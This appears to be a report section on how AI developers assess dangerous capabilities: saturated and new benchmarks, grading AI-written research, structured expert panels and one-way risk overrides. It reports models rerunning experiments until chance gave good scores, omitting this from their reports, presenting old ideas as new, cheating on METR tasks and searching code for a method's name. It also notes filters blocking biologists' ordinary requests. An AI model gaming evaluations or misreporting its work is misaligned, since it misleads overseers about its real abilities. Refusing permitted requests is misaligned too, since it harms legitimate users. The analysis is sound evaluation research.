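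The test therefore did not stay useful for long, even though its questions were hard for most virologists. METR has had the same problem. Most of the tasks behind its original time-horizon measurements took people eight hours or less, so METR added longer ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges that even the expanded set was nearly saturated by early 2026.

### Grading open-ended work

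Some abilities can't be tested with an answer key. A developer can count how many virology questions a model gets right, but someone has to read a research paper to decide whether it contains a good idea.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that needed this kind of reading even though it produced a score. Researchers asked two models to invent a new way of training AI, giving each 3,000 hours of GPU time (a GPU is the kind of chip used to train AI) and no internet access. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

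On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of the improvement fell outside the task. After adjusting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models made their results look better by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a good score. Sol's report didn't mention this, and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing. The reports also presented existing ideas as new. A developer that relied on the models' own summaries would have concluded that AI was much better at research than it was.

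Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days and $3,000 for running the model. The researchers who had spent months on the original papers, and so were especially well qualified to judge, graded the agents' work as if for a leading conference. One of the agents' papers scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

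The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred the approach they had chosen themselves, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. But the graders' complaints were specific. For example, one agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Both graders were also impressed by the literature reviews and found some minor results interesting.

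An AI reviewer had already raised many of the same complaints, but had listed the most serious ones alongside minor concerns. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing their approach. The human experts mainly helped by identifying which faults were fatal to the papers.

It's unclear whether AI reviewers can take over this job. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers rated papers by AI agents as good or borderline for a workshop, but nobody had checked the reviewers' standards against human decisions.

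Human grading is also unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A single expert's grade for a model's weapons plan or research proposal may be no more reliable.

### When the test is saturated

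A saturated test can no longer distinguish between the strongest models, and experts can't change that by studying the scores more closely. But they can use what is known about older models to interpret the results of a harder test. Suppose four models score 60%, 80%, 98% and 98% on the old test, and thorough testing has shown that the first three lack a dangerous capability. On a harder test, the same models score 5%, 12%, 20% and 55%. The new test separates the last two models, and the newest scores far above any model known to lack the capability. This doesn't establish that a model scoring 55% is dangerous, but it means the reassuring findings about the earlier models can't be extended to the newest one.

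This requires the developer to keep its old models and test them with the same care over prompts and tools. The developer could also replace a test gradually. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, who build evaluations from experts' standards, aim to keep about 65% of their questions each round and refresh the rest. The developer can then use the shared questions to compare models over time. If models saturate those questions too, the developer still needs the harder test.

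In the meantime, experts may have to decide from other evidence. After METR rejected its own time-horizon figures for Sol, it considered the model's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI progress. It judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Later tests support this clinical judgment. Sol fell well short of the human method in Epoch AI's test. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their projects with a version of Sol, it failed in much the same ways as the earlier agent.

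But METR's argument assumed that Sol followed the existing trend, and a saturated test is least helpful when a model departs from it. An expert who relies on the trend should say what evidence would show that a model has departed from it. For Sol, solving several of METR's longest tasks without cheating would have been a clear warning.

### When the test is new

A new test may separate models well, but there is no record of what its scores have meant. Experts have to judge what each score would mean, and they should do so before seeing the result. Otherwise a developer can look at a score of 40% and decide that only 50% would have been worrying.

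Parry and colleagues tried something like this with the laboratory trial, asking their forecasters how the risk of a major human-caused outbreak would change if a future trial found greater benefits from AI. The median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% if a quarter of the AI group and 5% of the group without AI completed the tasks, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

These forecasts link each possible score to a consequence, as a record of outcomes would for an older test. They are still opinions, from people whose median prediction for the trial was five times too high. But the forecasters committed to them in advance, so a developer could base a trigger on them and others could argue about it before the next trial.

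Developers can also create a partial history by giving the new test to older models and to people. The results would show how fast scores are rising and how well a skilled person scores. They wouldn't show what people could do in the real world with a model that gets a given score, so this history is much less informative than the records behind an actuarial rule.

A new test can become uninformative before it has a track record. By the time Owen and Bye finished their write-up, newer models had apparently memorized the paper containing the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reproducing that method, and it searched the starting code for the method's name, so its score measures something different from Sol's. Epoch AI plans to expand the test and repeat the approach, which could keep models from relying on memorized methods if the researchers use new papers. Experts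 would then have to judge whether each new problem was as hard as the last.

### Structured ways to collect judgments

The way a developer collects expert opinions can make them more accurate without giving the experts any new information. The most important step is to have experts record their ratings separately before they discuss the case. When the errors of *n* equally good experts have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the error in their average rating, as a share of one expert's error, is

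√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

Averaging the estimates of six experts whose errors are unrelated reduces the error to 41% of one expert's. If the errors correlate at 0.5, because the experts have talked or have all read the same memo, averaging reduces it only to 76%. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the experts share, so a hundred more virologists would probably still have overestimated the novices.

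Discussion afterward can be useful, since one expert may have noticed a fault in the test that the others missed. The experts can then revise their ratings privately. Parry and colleagues contacted their forecasters again after three months and told them the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Their estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together, but that doesn't show they became more accurate. Because the forecasters learned both things at once, nobody can tell how much of the change came from seeing other people's views.

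Experts should also answer separate questions instead of giving one overall verdict. The best evidence for this comes from job interviews. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer rates each answer on a fixed scale. In a 2022 reanalysis, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that interview ratings correlate with job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

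Kahneman saw a similar improvement in the 1950s, when he redesigned the Israeli army's interviews for new recruits after his confident predictions about officer candidates had failed. Interviewers had to ask factual questions about six traits, such as punctuality and sociability, and score each trait before moving on to the next. They complained that this turned them into robots, so Kahneman let them add an intuitive overall rating at the end. Both the sum of the six scores and the intuitive rating predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had.

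That result led to the mediating assessments protocol, a method for business decisions such as acquisitions. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony proposed it in 2019 in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. Decision-makers first list the separate questions on which the decision depends. They answer each one from the facts, as independently as possible, and make the final decision only when all the answers are in. Kahneman said in an interview published in the NZ Herald that one of the protocol's main purposes is "basically to delay intuition".

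An AI developer could use the protocol for CB-2 with little change. The questions might be whether a model produces new ideas, notices flaws in its plans, makes realistic technical estimates and reports published findings correctly, the four areas where Anthropic cited weaknesses. Different experts could answer different questions, so that a brilliant idea from the model wouldn't affect the rating of its estimates. Fixing the list in advance would also prevent the developer from adding a disqualifying weakness after seeing the results.

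There is little direct evidence for the protocol, because Kahneman and colleagues based it on research about hiring. Researchers can also check job interviewers' judgments against how people later perform. The structure should still reduce noise in a capability determination, but a developer can't assume it will double accuracy, as it seems to in hiring.

The protocol leaves the last step to people's judgment, while the research on rules supports combining the answers in a fixed way. Kahneman's results with recruits lend some support to both, because the formula and the delayed intuition did about equally well. To choose between them, a developer could record both the formula's result and the panel's conclusion, then compare them with the results of later, stronger tests.

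A fixed formula for combining ratings has to match how the capability works. Suppose a model's median ratings on four abilities, on a scale from 0 to 4, are 3, 3, 3 and 1. The average is 2.5, which looks fairly high. But if a weapons program can't succeed without the fourth ability and has no other way to get it, the rating of 1 should determine the overall judgment. If the program could hire a person to do that part, the average is a better guide. Biologists should decide which case applies before anyone rates the model.

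The written descriptions of each rating also matter. When experts in Goldfarb's project keep disagreeing about an item, the team treats this as a sign that the definition may be unclear and revises it. On two standards for the quality of news sources, the experts' agreement reached 0.83 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. If AI red-teamers can't agree on whether a model's advice deserves a 2 or a 3, clarifying the descriptions of those ratings might help more than adding another red-teamer.

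Developers can also find out which experts deserve the most trust. Parry and colleagues ranked their forecasters on 12 questions with known answers. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of viruses. A panel could still use both, with virologists identifying the hard steps and forecasters estimating how likely a novice is to complete them. Asking each panelist to predict test results due within a few months would give them feedback that capability determinations rarely provide.

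Experts should rarely override a formula, and they should give a written reason when they do. Overrides are easier to score later if the expert also makes a prediction. For example, an expert who blames a low score on the test harness can predict what the model will score with a better harness, and testers may be able to check the next day. A claim that the model "lacks judgment" is harder to check, so the expert should name a task that the model will fail and say how many attempts it should get.

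### Overrides that can only raise the risk

A developer could go further and let experts raise a rule's estimate of risk but never lower it. The argument for this is that the people running the company usually have a commercial reason to want a low estimate. Nobody could persuade the company to skip safeguards for a model that the rule puts over a threshold, but a worried expert could still stop the company from treating a model as safe when the rule puts it under the threshold.

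A one-way system would allow Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5's low virology score, because the experts concluded that the model was more capable than the score implied. It might not allow METR's judgment about Sol. If a developer's rule had counted successful cheating and treated a time horizon above 200 hours as crossing the threshold, Sol would have crossed it. METR had good reason to doubt that figure, but the developer would still have had to apply the safeguards until it had a better test.

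Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous. A rule catches eight of them and wrongly flags nine of the 90 harmless models. The rule clears the other 83, two of which are dangerous. Experts review those 83 and flag nine more, including one of the dangerous ones. They have prevented one miss but added eight false alarms, raising the total from nine to 17. Their extra caution is worth it if missing one dangerous model is worse than raising eight false alarms.

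The overrides are worthwhile if a miss is more than eight times as bad as a false alarm, so they are clearly worthwhile if a miss is 19 times as bad. But if the experts had flagged 30 models to find the one dangerous model, they would have caused 29 false alarms, and at that ratio the developer would have done better without the overrides.

The number of experts needed to override the rule also matters. Suppose six experts judge independently, and each would wrongly flag 5% of harmless models and spot 30% of the dangerous ones that the rule missed. If any one expert can raise the estimate, the panel catches 88% of the missed dangerous models but flags 26% of the harmless ones. If at least two must agree, it catches 58% and flags 3%. Real experts' errors overlap, so the difference between requiring one expert and requiring two would be smaller.

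These studies provide no direct evidence of how often experts would misuse a one-way override for AI. The laboratory trial suggests that misuse is a risk, because virologists who expect 40% of novices to succeed with AI will raise many false alarms if only 5% do. Blame also encourages false alarms, because an expert who stays silent about a dangerous model may face serious consequences, while a false alarm mostly harms the company and users, such as the biologists whose ordinary requests Anthropic's filters blocked.

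One-way overrides also do nothing when experts underestimate the risk. Experts who thought AI wouldn't match top virologists until after 2030 would have had little reason to raise the estimate for o3. The override adds protection only when experts think a model is more dangerous than the rule indicates, and they have to be right about which models those are.

A developer can limit the false alarms by giving each override an expiry date. The developer would apply the safeguards at once, and the expert would name a test that could settle the concern. If the model failed that test under good conditions, the override would lapse unless someone gave a new reason to keep it. If the rule itself raises too many alarms, the developer can change it for future models after running the new version on past ones to see which results would differ.
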